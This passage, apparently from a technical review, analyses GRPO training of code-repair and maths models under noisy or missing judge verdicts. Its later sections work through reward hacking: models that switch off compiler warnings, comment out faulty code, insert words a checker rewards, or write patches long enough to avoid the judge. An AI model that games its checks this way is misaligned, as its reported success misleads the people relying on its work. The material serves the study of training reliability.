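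Giving a missing verdict a reward of 0 is the opposite extreme, because it treats a correct repair like code that doesn't compile. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that writes web interfaces, which a language model then judges. In the final version of its reward, an interface that doesn't render gets 0.10, one that renders with almost no content gets 0.15, and a fuller one gets between 0.20 and 1. If the judge reports an error, the interface gets 0, which is less than it would get for not rendering at all. The paper calls such outputs masked, so they may not produce an update of their own, but the 0 would still distort the advantages of the other outputs if it were included in the group's mean.

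The compile-repair study's 0.5 avoids this, although it didn't protect the unchecked repair in the easy group.

The group-mean rule of Mishra and colleagues gives the unchecked patch an advantage of zero, which somewhat weakens the update. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that an attempt with zero advantage still counts in the batch average, so if half of the attempts have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them. With one neutral sample in eight, the reduction is small. The neutral reward also lowers the standard deviation, which enlarges the other advantages, so the update is only about 6% smaller than if the software had removed the sample.

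*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains interactive agents, removes attempts affected by server faults before normalization. Its software calculates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining attempts, and it also leaves the faulty attempts' tokens out when averaging the loss. In the table, removal still increases the compile-only advantage, because the group has lost one of its two good examples. If a compile-only patch had lost its verdict instead, the two remaining compile-only patches would each have an advantage of +0.17, close to the correct +0.16. When verdicts go missing by chance, removal loses both kinds of patch in proportion, without mislabelling any.

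The rule depends on knowing whether the agent or the server caused the fault. *Explore More, Drift Less* counts an attempt as a failure if the agent caused a timeout by writing an infinite loop. If such a failure is wrongly attributed to the server, removing the attempt makes the group look better than it was. If a server fault is attributed to the agent, the attempt wrongly counts as a failure. The paper reports no known exact way to separate the two when an agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment. Code judges have the same problem, since either a busy server or an excessively long patch may cause a timeout.

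Smaller groups also give noisier updates. If the attempts are independent, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number that remain, so keeping four of eight reduces it by about 30%. *GD²PO* (2026), which filters out attempts whose different rewards conflict, compensates by multiplying each group's update by the fraction of attempts kept, so a group with four of its eight attempts left would count half as much as a full one.

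Losing correct attempts can lower accuracy even when plenty remain. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tested this on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For prompts on which at least half of the attempts succeeded, it discarded correct attempts until there were as many incorrect ones. Average accuracy fell from 34.5% to 33.2%, and the discarding saved almost no time. The drop is small, and deliberate discarding isn't the same as random loss, but a pipeline that mostly loses verdicts on correct repairs would be doing something similar.

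A stricter policy is to discard the whole group. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) does this whenever an attempt has an unknown reward, which it describes as "neither a pass nor a confirmed failure". One of its training runs had 11 unknown rewards, so it discarded at most 11 groups. The losses become large as missing verdicts become more common. If 2% of verdicts go missing independently, a pipeline with eight compiled attempts per group would discard 15% of its groups. If long patches lose verdicts more often, the pipeline would also discard more of the build errors that need long repairs, and the model would get less practice on them.

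### Asking again, replacing and reweighting

Retrying a request to the judge works better if the retry avoids the failing server. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes a system that detects failing servers during training and sends retries to healthy ones. The system handles the servers that generate the model's attempts, but the same design would suit a judge.

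The pipeline could also replace the unchecked patch with a new attempt. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach in evaluation. When the test setup rather than the agent determined the outcome of a run, the researchers repeat the task on a clean account and use the new result. In compile repair, a new attempt can take up to 50 steps, so it uses far more compute than another call to the judge. Replacement can also bias the sample toward short patches. If long patches never get a verdict and the pipeline keeps sampling until it has eight patches with verdicts, every group will be complete but will contain only patches short enough for the judge.

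Statisticians often handle data missing at random by giving more weight to similar cases that they did observe. If only half of long patches get a verdict, each judged long patch would count twice. This requires a good estimate of the chance of getting a verdict. *PAIR* (2026), which uses such weights when a training run allocates its attempts unevenly, derives the error that results from a wrong estimate. If the true chance is ρ and the software assumes ρ̂, the relative error in that part of the update is

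ρ/ρ̂ − 1

If long patches have a 40% chance of getting a verdict but the weights assume 50%, those patches get 20% too little weight. If no long patch ever gets a verdict, there are no long-patch rewards to reweight. *PAIR* also warns that its exact result no longer holds once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because the standard deviation depends on the same random rewards.

### Masked attempts that still count

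A masked attempt produces no gradient, but its reward may still affect the advantages of the other attempts if the software calculates them before masking. Suppose a group has one correct repair, five compile-only patches and two attempts that ended because of technical faults. The software can remove those two before it calculates the advantages, or it can give them a reward of 0, calculate the advantages for all eight attempts and then mask the two.

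| Attempt | Faulty attempts removed first | Faulty attempts counted as 0, then masked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | +2.24 | +1.88 |
| Each compile-only patch | −0.45 | +0.21 |
| Each faulty attempt | no update | no update (−1.46 before masking) |

The two zeros lower the mean reward from 0.58 to 0.44, so the compile-only patches, which score 0.5, are now above average and are reinforced instead of penalized. Before masking, the eight advantages sum to zero, with a total of +2.92 for the six valid attempts and −2.92 for the two faulty ones. Masking removes the two negative advantages, so the update makes all six valid attempts more likely, including the five that only compile.

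The compile-repair pipeline handles masked attempts this way, though it doesn't mask failed semantic checks. Li and colleagues say that the masked attempts "affect only the group mean/variance", and explain that this keeps the group size fixed at eight.

A fixed group size is convenient for the software, and the pipeline can keep it without including the zeros from missing verdicts in the mean. It could keep all eight attempts in the batch, calculate the mean and standard deviation from the valid ones and set the other advantages to zero. *Explore More, Drift Less* rejects scoring first and masking later because the false failure would remain in the group's statistics.

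Counting a zero in the group mean but masking its update doesn't make sense for either real failures or infrastructure faults. An agent that reaches the token limit without finishing has arguably failed, and its zero is evidence of how hard the task is. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the group mean as an estimate of the reward the model can expect on a prompt, so a real failure belongs in it, but the failed attempt should then also receive its negative update. If a container didn't start, the zero is not evidence about the model and shouldn't be in the mean at all.

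Missing verdicts make this worse. Suppose one of the five patches with 0.5 in the last example is a correct repair whose check failed. If it had received its proper reward of 1 and the two faulty attempts had been removed, both correct repairs would have an advantage of +1.41 and the four compile-only patches would have −0.71. In the pipeline as described, the unchecked repair and the compile-only patches all get +0.21. The failed check replaced a 1 with 0.5, and the masked faulty attempts added two zeros. By the counting rule above, both changes favor compile-only patches.

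How often this happens depends on how many attempts the pipeline masks, which the study doesn't report directly. If it masks 10% of them independently, more than half of all groups contain at least one masked attempt. The zeros don't always change the sign of an advantage, and they evidently didn't prevent the model from learning, since its accuracy rose by 15 points over the full training. Li and colleagues didn't test their rules for abnormal attempts one at a time, because training often collapsed in early trials when they switched off a single component. Masking the same attempts but leaving their zeros out of the mean would be a much smaller change, and a run with that change would measure how much the zeros lower accuracy.

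## Random errors and errors that follow a pattern

Several groups of researchers have concluded that wrong rewards mostly slow training down. If so, a pipeline that loses some verdicts only has to train a little longer. The argument has three premises:

1. The chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct, and not on anything else about it.
2. The checker does better than chance, so its J is positive.
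3. Training continues for long enough.

If all three hold, correct outputs receive higher rewards than incorrect ones on average, and the updates keep shifting probability towards them. Training with a noisy checker then reaches the same result as training with a perfect one but takes longer, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate".

### Learning when J is positive, zero or negative

Take a single prompt and let p be the probability that the model's output is wrong. In the simplest version of the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the average GRPO update changes p at the rate

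dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J determines the direction. With a positive J, wrong outputs die out. With a J of zero, p only drifts by chance, and with a negative J the wrong outputs take over. If the model never solves the prompt (p = 1), nothing changes even with a perfect checker, because there is no correct output to reinforce.

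To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests and flipped the test results at random, independently for each output. They ran 1,410 updates with groups of eight and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Incorrect outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Problems solved after training |
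|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The checker in the second row has the same error rates as the hypothetical judge in the first section's 100-patch example, but it still produced almost three quarters of the improvement that a perfect checker did.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 have different results. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but under those formulas the error rate should eventually fall faster without false negatives, which is the opposite of what happened here. The results probably differ because this model was still at an early stage. When only 12.8% of answers are correct, a checker that makes only false rejections gives few rewards of 1, so σ is small and the equation gives learning about 2.3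 times as fast as with false acceptances. Once the model solves a problem more than half the time, the equation gives faster learning with false acceptances. Similarly, in the single groups in the previous section, false acceptances did most harm when correct repairs were rare.

The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a checker only slightly worse than chance. Cut-off outputs may explain part of it. The training software gave 0, in place of a verdict, to any output that reached the length limit, and a model that is getting worse may write longer outputs. Rad and colleagues suggest that these zeros acted as additional false negatives and lowered J further.

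A positive average J doesn't guarantee that training with a judge will improve the model. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a trained model worse than it had started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These results are hard to explain if J is all that matters. The compile-repair judge agreed with its reviewers 90% of the time, which falls between the two figures, but they don't set a threshold for other tasks because accuracy depends on the mix of outputs.

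### How long is long enough

According to Rad and colleagues, training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. This is right while the model solves a problem about half the time, but the delay grows as the model improves. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 25% of incorrect outputs and wrongly rejects 25% of correct ones. Solving the equation above gives the following comparison with a perfect checker:

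- Reducing the share of wrong outputs from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as many steps.
- Reducing it from 50% to 1% takes 4.9 times as many.

The reason is the division by σ. Under a perfect checker, σ shrinks as wrong outputs become rare, but a noisy checker keeps σ large by continuing to give some correct outputs zeros.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also can't confirm that the noisy runs would have caught up, since every one of them was still behind when training stopped. Even if they would have caught up later, a developer with a fixed budget gets a worse model.

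Sometimes more training wouldn't help even in theory. Many GRPO runs include a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. With this penalty, p settles where the pull towards the reference balances the push from the rewards. A lower J weakens the push, so p settles at a level with more wrong outputs, and more steps don't change that. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. Those runs used the penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. They also left out GRPO's clipping rule, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the noise alone doesn't explain the largest losses.

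### When mistakes depend on the output

The first premise is the most doubtful for a language model judge. Like Rad and colleagues, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a checker by two fixed error rates in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and they use those rates to derive corrections to the update. Two fixed rates don't describe a judge that confuses particular kinds of patch.

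Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones, but always accepts incorrect patches that switch off the compiler warning. If these make up 1% of incorrect patches, J falls from 0.700 to 0.692, too small a drop for an audit of ordinary size to detect. But they receive an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for correct repairs, so training favours them most. How far the behaviour spreads depends on whether the model writes such patches often enough to learn from them.

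*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of error under controlled conditions. It defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and as systematic if it depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a word it contains. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a property, and so change how often the checker errs, but it can't influence random errors this way.

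Their task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add any mistakes they wanted and still track the model's real accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four answers per problem and rewards of 0 or 1. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

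| What the checker gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
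| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three harmful outcomes. In a delay, real accuracy rises more slowly but eventually reaches about the same level as with a perfect checker. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, consistent with the argument above, but OLMo's 13.5-point loss when the checker rejected half the right answers was too large to call a delay. Rejecting a particular format also caused only a delay, because the model could switch to another format and then learn normally. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat certain English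 words, which made the language detector misclassify its output.

The systematic false positives harmed training far more. When the checker accepted answers within a tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every output received a reward of 1, so the groups had no differences in reward for the model to learn from, and accuracy stalled. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the model began otherwise reasonable solutions with it, and accuracy stalled for the same reason.

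When the checker rewarded the word "python", the model began writing Python code for the calculation and then stated an arbitrary result, since it couldn't run the code. It had learned the word along with the whole way of answering that usually accompanies it.

The results were similar with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and OLMo3-32B. However, the experiments used short sums and deliberately crude mistakes, while a real judge may have several weaker biases at once.

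### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues introduced conditional advantage. The idea is to measure how outputs with a certain feature would have fared under a perfect checker. Let S_t be the outputs that contain the feature t, and let A*(y) be the advantage that output y would get from correct rewards. The conditional advantage is the average over those outputs:

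C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y)

In a group of eight patches, four correct and four wrong, accurate rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1. If three patches add a log line and two of those are correct, the conditional advantage of adding a log line is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33. If two patches delete a whole statement and both are wrong, the conditional advantage of deleting a statement is −1. A real estimate would average over many groups. A judge that accepts any patch with a log line therefore rewards a feature that tends to accompany correct repairs, while a judge that accepts deletions rewards wrong repairs.

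The researchers then ran dozens of short training runs in which the checker accepted any output that contained a particular three-word phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Real accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
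| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused plateaus. They spread along with correct solutions until the checker accepted nearly everything. "Reason step by" was common and had a negative conditional advantage, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a conditional advantage almost as negative but was half as common. The model learned to solve the problems without it, and the checker's mistake did no noticeable harm.

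So two things matter together: how often the model already shows the behaviour, and whether that behaviour tends to occur with right or wrong answers. Measuring the second requires reliable labels, which developers lack when they need a judge. A human audit like the one in the compile-repair study could give a rough estimate for common features of patches, but not for rare ones.

### Why the initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome

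An audit before training measures the checker's error rate on the outputs the model writes at that time. This is enough for random errors, whose rate stays the same during training, but not for systematic errors, whose rate changes as training changes the model's outputs.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing two checkers, one that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one and another that accepted such errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, particularly for OLMo. This is probably because errors in both directions partly cancel, while one-sided errors steadily train the model to overestimate or underestimate.

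A checker's error rate also depends on the model whose answers it checks. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other two models gave it no false positives, and the model learned as if the checker were perfect.

The effect of a checker's mistake also depends on how consistently the checker rewards it. When the checker accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't learn to produce these outputs. This is somewhat reassuring about language model judges, which rarely accept a bad pattern every time. But how often a judge must accept a bad pattern before a model learns it surely depends on how hard it is to get the reward by doing the task correctly.

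Some properties are also hard for a model to control. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that accepted any output within a certain length range. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The exceptions included ranges around 300 tokens, the length of a normal correct solution, which the model reached without special effort.

### Errors that cluster by prompt

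The argument from Rad and colleagues also needs the errors within a group to be independent of each other, at least for a given prompt. The correlation of 0.53 that Xin found seems to contradict this. But a pooled correlation can arise even if the errors for each prompt are entirely independent. Suppose a checker errs on 10% of outputs for half of the prompts and on 90% for the other half, and flips a coin with those odds each time. The correlation across all the groups is then

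0.4² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

where 0.4 is the distance of each rate from the average of 0.5. This is already higher than Xin's figure. Differences in difficulty between prompts could therefore account for all of it.

The figure also comes from comparing the checkers' verdicts with the answer key, without the human labels that Xin collected, so some of the apparent checker errors may be wrong answers by the model. The breakdown by answer type is more informative. Errors hardly cluster for answers with units (a correlation of about 0), but they cluster strongly for fractions (0.47) and square roots (0.69). A checker that misreads square roots will tend to misread all eight answers to the same question.

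Independence within each prompt doesn't guarantee the optimistic conclusion. A checker that is always right on 90% of prompts and always wrong on the other 10% has an average J of 0.8. But J is −1 on the prompts it gets wrong, and more training makes the model worse on those. What the model learns from other prompts may partly offset this, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts. The equation treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out this effect.

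Weak unit tests are a realistic source of such persistent errors, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured their effect on training. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One version was rewarded for programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other was rewarded for programs that passed about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version with five random seeds.

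The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks hardly differed. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference of less than 1.5 points as no meaningful loss.

Part of the explanation is that many of the supposed false positives weren't errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward by passing the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and found that 48% involved real bugs. The rest failed because the generated tests had faults or arbitrary requirements. Still, more than a thousand rewards for buggy code had no measurable effect.

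Another reason is that the bugs had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and their share didn't grow during training or when Zhang doubled the length of training. These false positives were systematic, but the model couldn't exploit them because a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise doesn't help with the next. It therefore had no general habit to learn, such as writing "Certainly".

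The experiment used a small model on short exercises, and in one of the three model families, training with weak tests seemed to help less on new tasks that also had weak tests. The experiment doesn't rule out that a larger model could learn what weak test suites generally fail to check and, for example, skip the handling of unusual inputs everywhere.

### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

Published claims about noisy rewards seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Zhu and Kang (2026) call claims of this kind invalid in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

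One of Zhu and Kang's objections is to the data in an earlier study, which trained a model on answer keys consisting of a model's own wrong answers. The keys were supposedly 100% incorrect, yet the trained model did almost as well as with correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right, either because the question had several valid answers or because the checker hadn't recognised an equivalent expression. After a systematic review, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 questions with wrong keys. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct keys, and no better than when rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

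They also object that random flips don't resemble real mistakes. For example, suppose the model is asked for 7 × 8 and gives the correct answer, 56, in 50% of attempts, 54 in 30% and other numbers in the remaining 20%.

| Answer | Reward with the correct key | Flipped reward | Reward if the key wrongly says 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 54 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 |

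The flip rewards every wrong answer, while a wrong key rewards only one, which the model already tends to give because the key came from the model itself. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, so the model was being rewarded for mistakes it made easily. The model trained on wrong keys also solved fewer questions than the untrained model when given several attempts at each.

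Gupta and Joshi resolve the conflict by pointing out that the two sides studied different kinds of noise, but the measured losses at similar noise rates are not very different. Flipping 40% of the questions cost 3.8 points on MATH-500, and wrong answer keys for 50% of the questions cost a little over 3. With 10% wrong keys, the average loss over five benchmarks was 1.5 points, which few people would call destructive. This comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differed. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about whether losing 3 or 4 points counts as tolerating noise.

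The two kinds of noise have different effects at higher rates. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half of the questions, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts for a J of zero, but it still learned when half of the questions had wrong keys. In the 7 × 8 example, flipping the rewards gives a J of −1, while the wrong key gives a J of only −0.6 because it also gives 0 to the 40% of wrong answers that differ from 54. If half of the questions are graded correctly, the average J is zero when the other half have flipped rewards and +0.2 when they have wrong keys.

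J does not fully explain these results. The model didn't collapse when 100% of the keys were wrong, even though a negative J implies that it would, perhaps because an answer that matches a plausible wrong key still has the right format and much of the right working. Training with random integers as keys did much worse, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Random integers almost never match an answer, so J is close to zero. But when one output in a group of 16 matches by luck, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, and the model probably learned mostly from these chance matches.

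Tolerance also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4.

Real annotation mistakes were more harmful than 10% wrong keys, but they were also far more common. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse when they trained on the original examples instead of the corrected ones. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a compile-repair run with faulty reference repairs, because in both a good checker compares the output with a bad reference.

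### The survey's main finding

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm from a checker's mistakes depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. The experiments above support this. Qwen lost 3.4 points when the checker randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, but 85 points when the errors depended on a keyword that was rare at first. When the model can't exploit the errors, their rate still determines the loss, as the graded results with wrong keys show.

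The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies about checkers for multi-step agents. General claims that training tolerates errors also need care when they don't distinguish between types of error. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests whether a judge's agreement with a stronger judge predicts how well the trained model performs, using judges that grade answers against lists of criteria. By its own account, it doesn't characterise which errors lead to which outcomes.

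The compile-repair judge wrongly accepted 24 patches, and for this reason their content matters at least as much as their number. Seventeen of them suppressed a compiler diagnostic or used some other blunt workaround. Unlike Zhang's assorted bugs, such workarounds can be applied to many different builds. Whether using them increases a model's reward depends on how often the judge rejects such patches, which the audit doesn't report.

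### Where missing verdicts fit

These experiments flipped rewards, added faulty rules or used bad tests and answer keys. None of them removed a judge's verdicts, so what follows is inference from errors with a similar structure.

A short server outage that affects scattered requests comes closest to random noise. If 10% of verdicts disappear regardless of the patch, J falls by a tenth, and learning to tell good repairs from ones that only compile should take roughly a tenth longer, or somewhat more near the end. The compiler's part of the layered reward stays at full strength, so missing verdicts also shift the emphasis from correct repairs to code that compiles.

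If an outage covers a whole batch, every compiled patch in it gets 0.5. Groups in which everything compiled produce no update, and updates from the other groups reward only compiling. The cause is unrelated to the patches, so the errors still count as random, but they all occur together. One such batch among hundreds should hardly matter, but an outage that goes unnoticed overnight could mean a long stretch of training on a compile-only reward, which favours the patches that the judge was supposed to catch.

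Timeouts on long patches are systematic. If the pipeline treats them as rejections, it acts like the checker that rejected a certain format, and the model probably loses little more than time by switching to short repairs. The problem is worse for builds that need a long repair. Egashira and colleagues note that a checker that rejects everything from one domain gives the model no useful signal there, so the model can at best plateau in that domain. Average accuracy might hide this if few builds need long repairs.

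If a rule accepts code whenever the check fails, any property that prevents a verdict triggers a false positive. Length is easier to exploit here than in the arithmetic experiment, where outputs had to fall within a range. A patch only has to exceed a limit, which a model can do by rewriting a whole file or adding comments. If long patches are usually worse than short ones, their conditional advantage is negative, which could lead to a collapse.

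If the judge again accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones, and accepted patches get a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, a model that succeeds on a share c of its ordinary attempts earns 0.2 + 0.7c on average. The model could instead write long, incorrect patches, a share m of which never get a verdict. These earn an average of 0.2 + 0.8m if a missing verdict counts as 1, or 0.2 + 0.3m if it counts as 0.5, as in NVIDIA's tutorial example. The table gives the share of missing verdicts above which the long patches earn more than the ordinary attempts.

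| Ordinary attempts that succeed | Missing verdict counts as 1 | Missing verdict counts as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 47% |
| 40% | 35% | 93% |
| 80% | 70% | never |

The harder the task, the fewer missing verdicts it takes. Even 0.5, which seems neutral, is higher than the average score of a model that usually fails. A patch that always exceeds the judge's limit has an m of 100%, which is enough in every row of the middle column and in the first two rows of the last column.

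Under the compile-repair study's rule, a patch that compiles but gets no verdict from the judge earns no more reward than a rejected one, so the model can't increase its reward by avoiding the judge.

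## Judge errors that the trained model learns to exploit

An exploitable false positive is a wrong output that the judge accepts because of some property the model can learn to produce. A single one does little harm, but each reward makes the model more likely to produce the same kind of output, which gives the judge more chances to accept it. Researchers call the result reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it was supposed to measure stagnates or falls.

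### How a rare mistake becomes a habit

The judge from the last section accepts 90% of correct patches, 20% of ordinary incorrect ones and every patch that switches off the compiler warning. This example assumes that every patch compiles, so rewards of 0.5 and 1 have the same effect as 0 and 1. In four steps, the trained model can develop a habit of switching off the warning.

1. The bad patch appears by chance. If 0.6% of attempts switch off the warning, about 5% of groups of eight contain at least one such patch, and so do about a third of batches of 64.
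2. It earns a positive advantage. If the judge accepts this patch and one correct repair but rejects the other six patches, both accepted patches get +1.73.
3. The model writes more of them. The update makes this patch more likely and, because all builds share the same parameters, probably makes similar patches for other builds more likely too.
4. Correct repairs earn less. With four accepted warning patches in the group instead of one, the correct repair's advantage falls from +1.73 to +0.77, and with seven it falls to zero. A correct repair that the judge wrongly rejects in that last group gets −2.65.

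The table shows the share of each kind of patch over many updates. In this simplified calculation, each update multiplies a kind's share by e^r, where r is its average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The calculation omits the division by the standard deviation, which affects how fast the shares change but not the path they follow.

| Round | Correct repairs | Warning switched off | Other incorrect patches | Average reward |
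|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.6% | 59.4% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 93.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| 40 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| 60 | 14.2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Correct repairs spread quickly at first because the judge is usually right about ordinary mistakes. Patches that switch off the warning then slowly replace them. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong, and one who stops at round 10 would conclude that the judge works well.

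The bad patches eventually outnumber correct repairs only because the judge accepts them more often (100% against 90%). If it accepted 80% of bad patches, correct repairs would eventually outnumber them, but this could take a long time on a hard build. Suppose that 1% of attempts are correct and 10% switch off the warning. After ten rounds, 77% of patches would switch off the warning, and correct repairs wouldn't overtake them until round 24. If the model never writes a correct repair for a build, there are no correct repairs to displace the bad patch.

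### Training on compile success alone

In one run of the compile-repair study, Li and colleagues started again from the base model and trained it only on compile success, with a reward of 1 for code that compiles and 0 for code that doesn't. A pipeline that skipped every semantic check would have the same effect, because the layered reward would then be 0.5 for every patch that compiles and 0 for all others.

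Such a reward still carries some information about correctness. Based on the judge's verdicts on the layered model's evaluation attempts, a compile-only checker would accept all the correct repairs and 74% of the incorrect attempts, so its J would be 0.26. That would be enough for slow progress if its errors were random, but they all fall on patches that compile, and among those patches J is zero.

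The compile rate rose sharply early in training and then fell, and it was less stable than under the layered reward. The share of repairs that both compiled and passed the semantic check stagnated or fell slightly on both the training and evaluation builds. Under the layered reward, it rose steadily.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned shortcuts that satisfy the compiler, such as commenting out the faulty code. This is plausible, but they don't report how many of the patches were shortcuts, and the falling compile rate doesn't fit the explanation very well. A model that had learned to silence the compiler should have kept its compile rate high, like the rising reward in the table above. The model's text edits also failed more often as training went on, so it may have been getting worse at using its tools, which would lower both compile success and correctness. The run shows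 that rewarding compile success didn't produce more correct repairs, but it is weaker evidence that exploitation was the reason.

### Three runs from one checkpoint

The study's other comparison is better controlled. The researchers trained with the layered reward for 239 updates, then continued from that checkpoint in three ways. The table gives the results on the 400 evaluation samples. Each edit replaces an exact piece of text in a file, and it fails if, for example, that text isn't there.

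| Training after the checkpoint | Judged consistent | Compiled but not accepted | Did not compile | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 47.5% | 36.75% | 15.75% | 71.7% |
| Layered reward | 48.0% | 38.25% | 13.75% | 81.1% |
| Layered reward and step scores | 53.0% | 36.75% | 10.25% | 84.7% |

The layered model beat the binary one by two patches out of 400, with a single training run of each, which is far too small a lead to show that partial credit for compiling improves accuracy. Partial credit may have helped in other ways, since the binary model's compile rate fell from 87.75% to 84.25% during the comparison and its share of successful edits fell from 79.1% to 71.7%. Adding step scores made a larger difference to accuracy and shortened the average attempt from 23.5 steps to 17.0.

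There is little sign that the 0.5 reward for compile-only patches also taught the model to settle for them. The layered model had only six more patches in the "compiled but not accepted" column than the binary model. The counting rule from the section on updates may explain this. Compile-only patches gain probability only in groups with more zeros than ones, and by this stage far more attempts earned a 1 than a 0, at least on the evaluation builds.

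The judge that graded these evaluations, Kimi-K2.5, had also supplied the training rewards and the step scores, so a model that had learned to fool it would score higher without writing better repairs. The human audit gives some reassurance. The compile-only model never received a reward from the judge and so could not learn its weaknesses. If training had taught the other three models to fool the judge, the reviewers should have agreed with its verdicts less often on their patches than on the compile-only model's. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 89 of the compile-only model's 100 audited patches, and the figures for the three models trained with the judge's verdicts were 90, 90 and 91.

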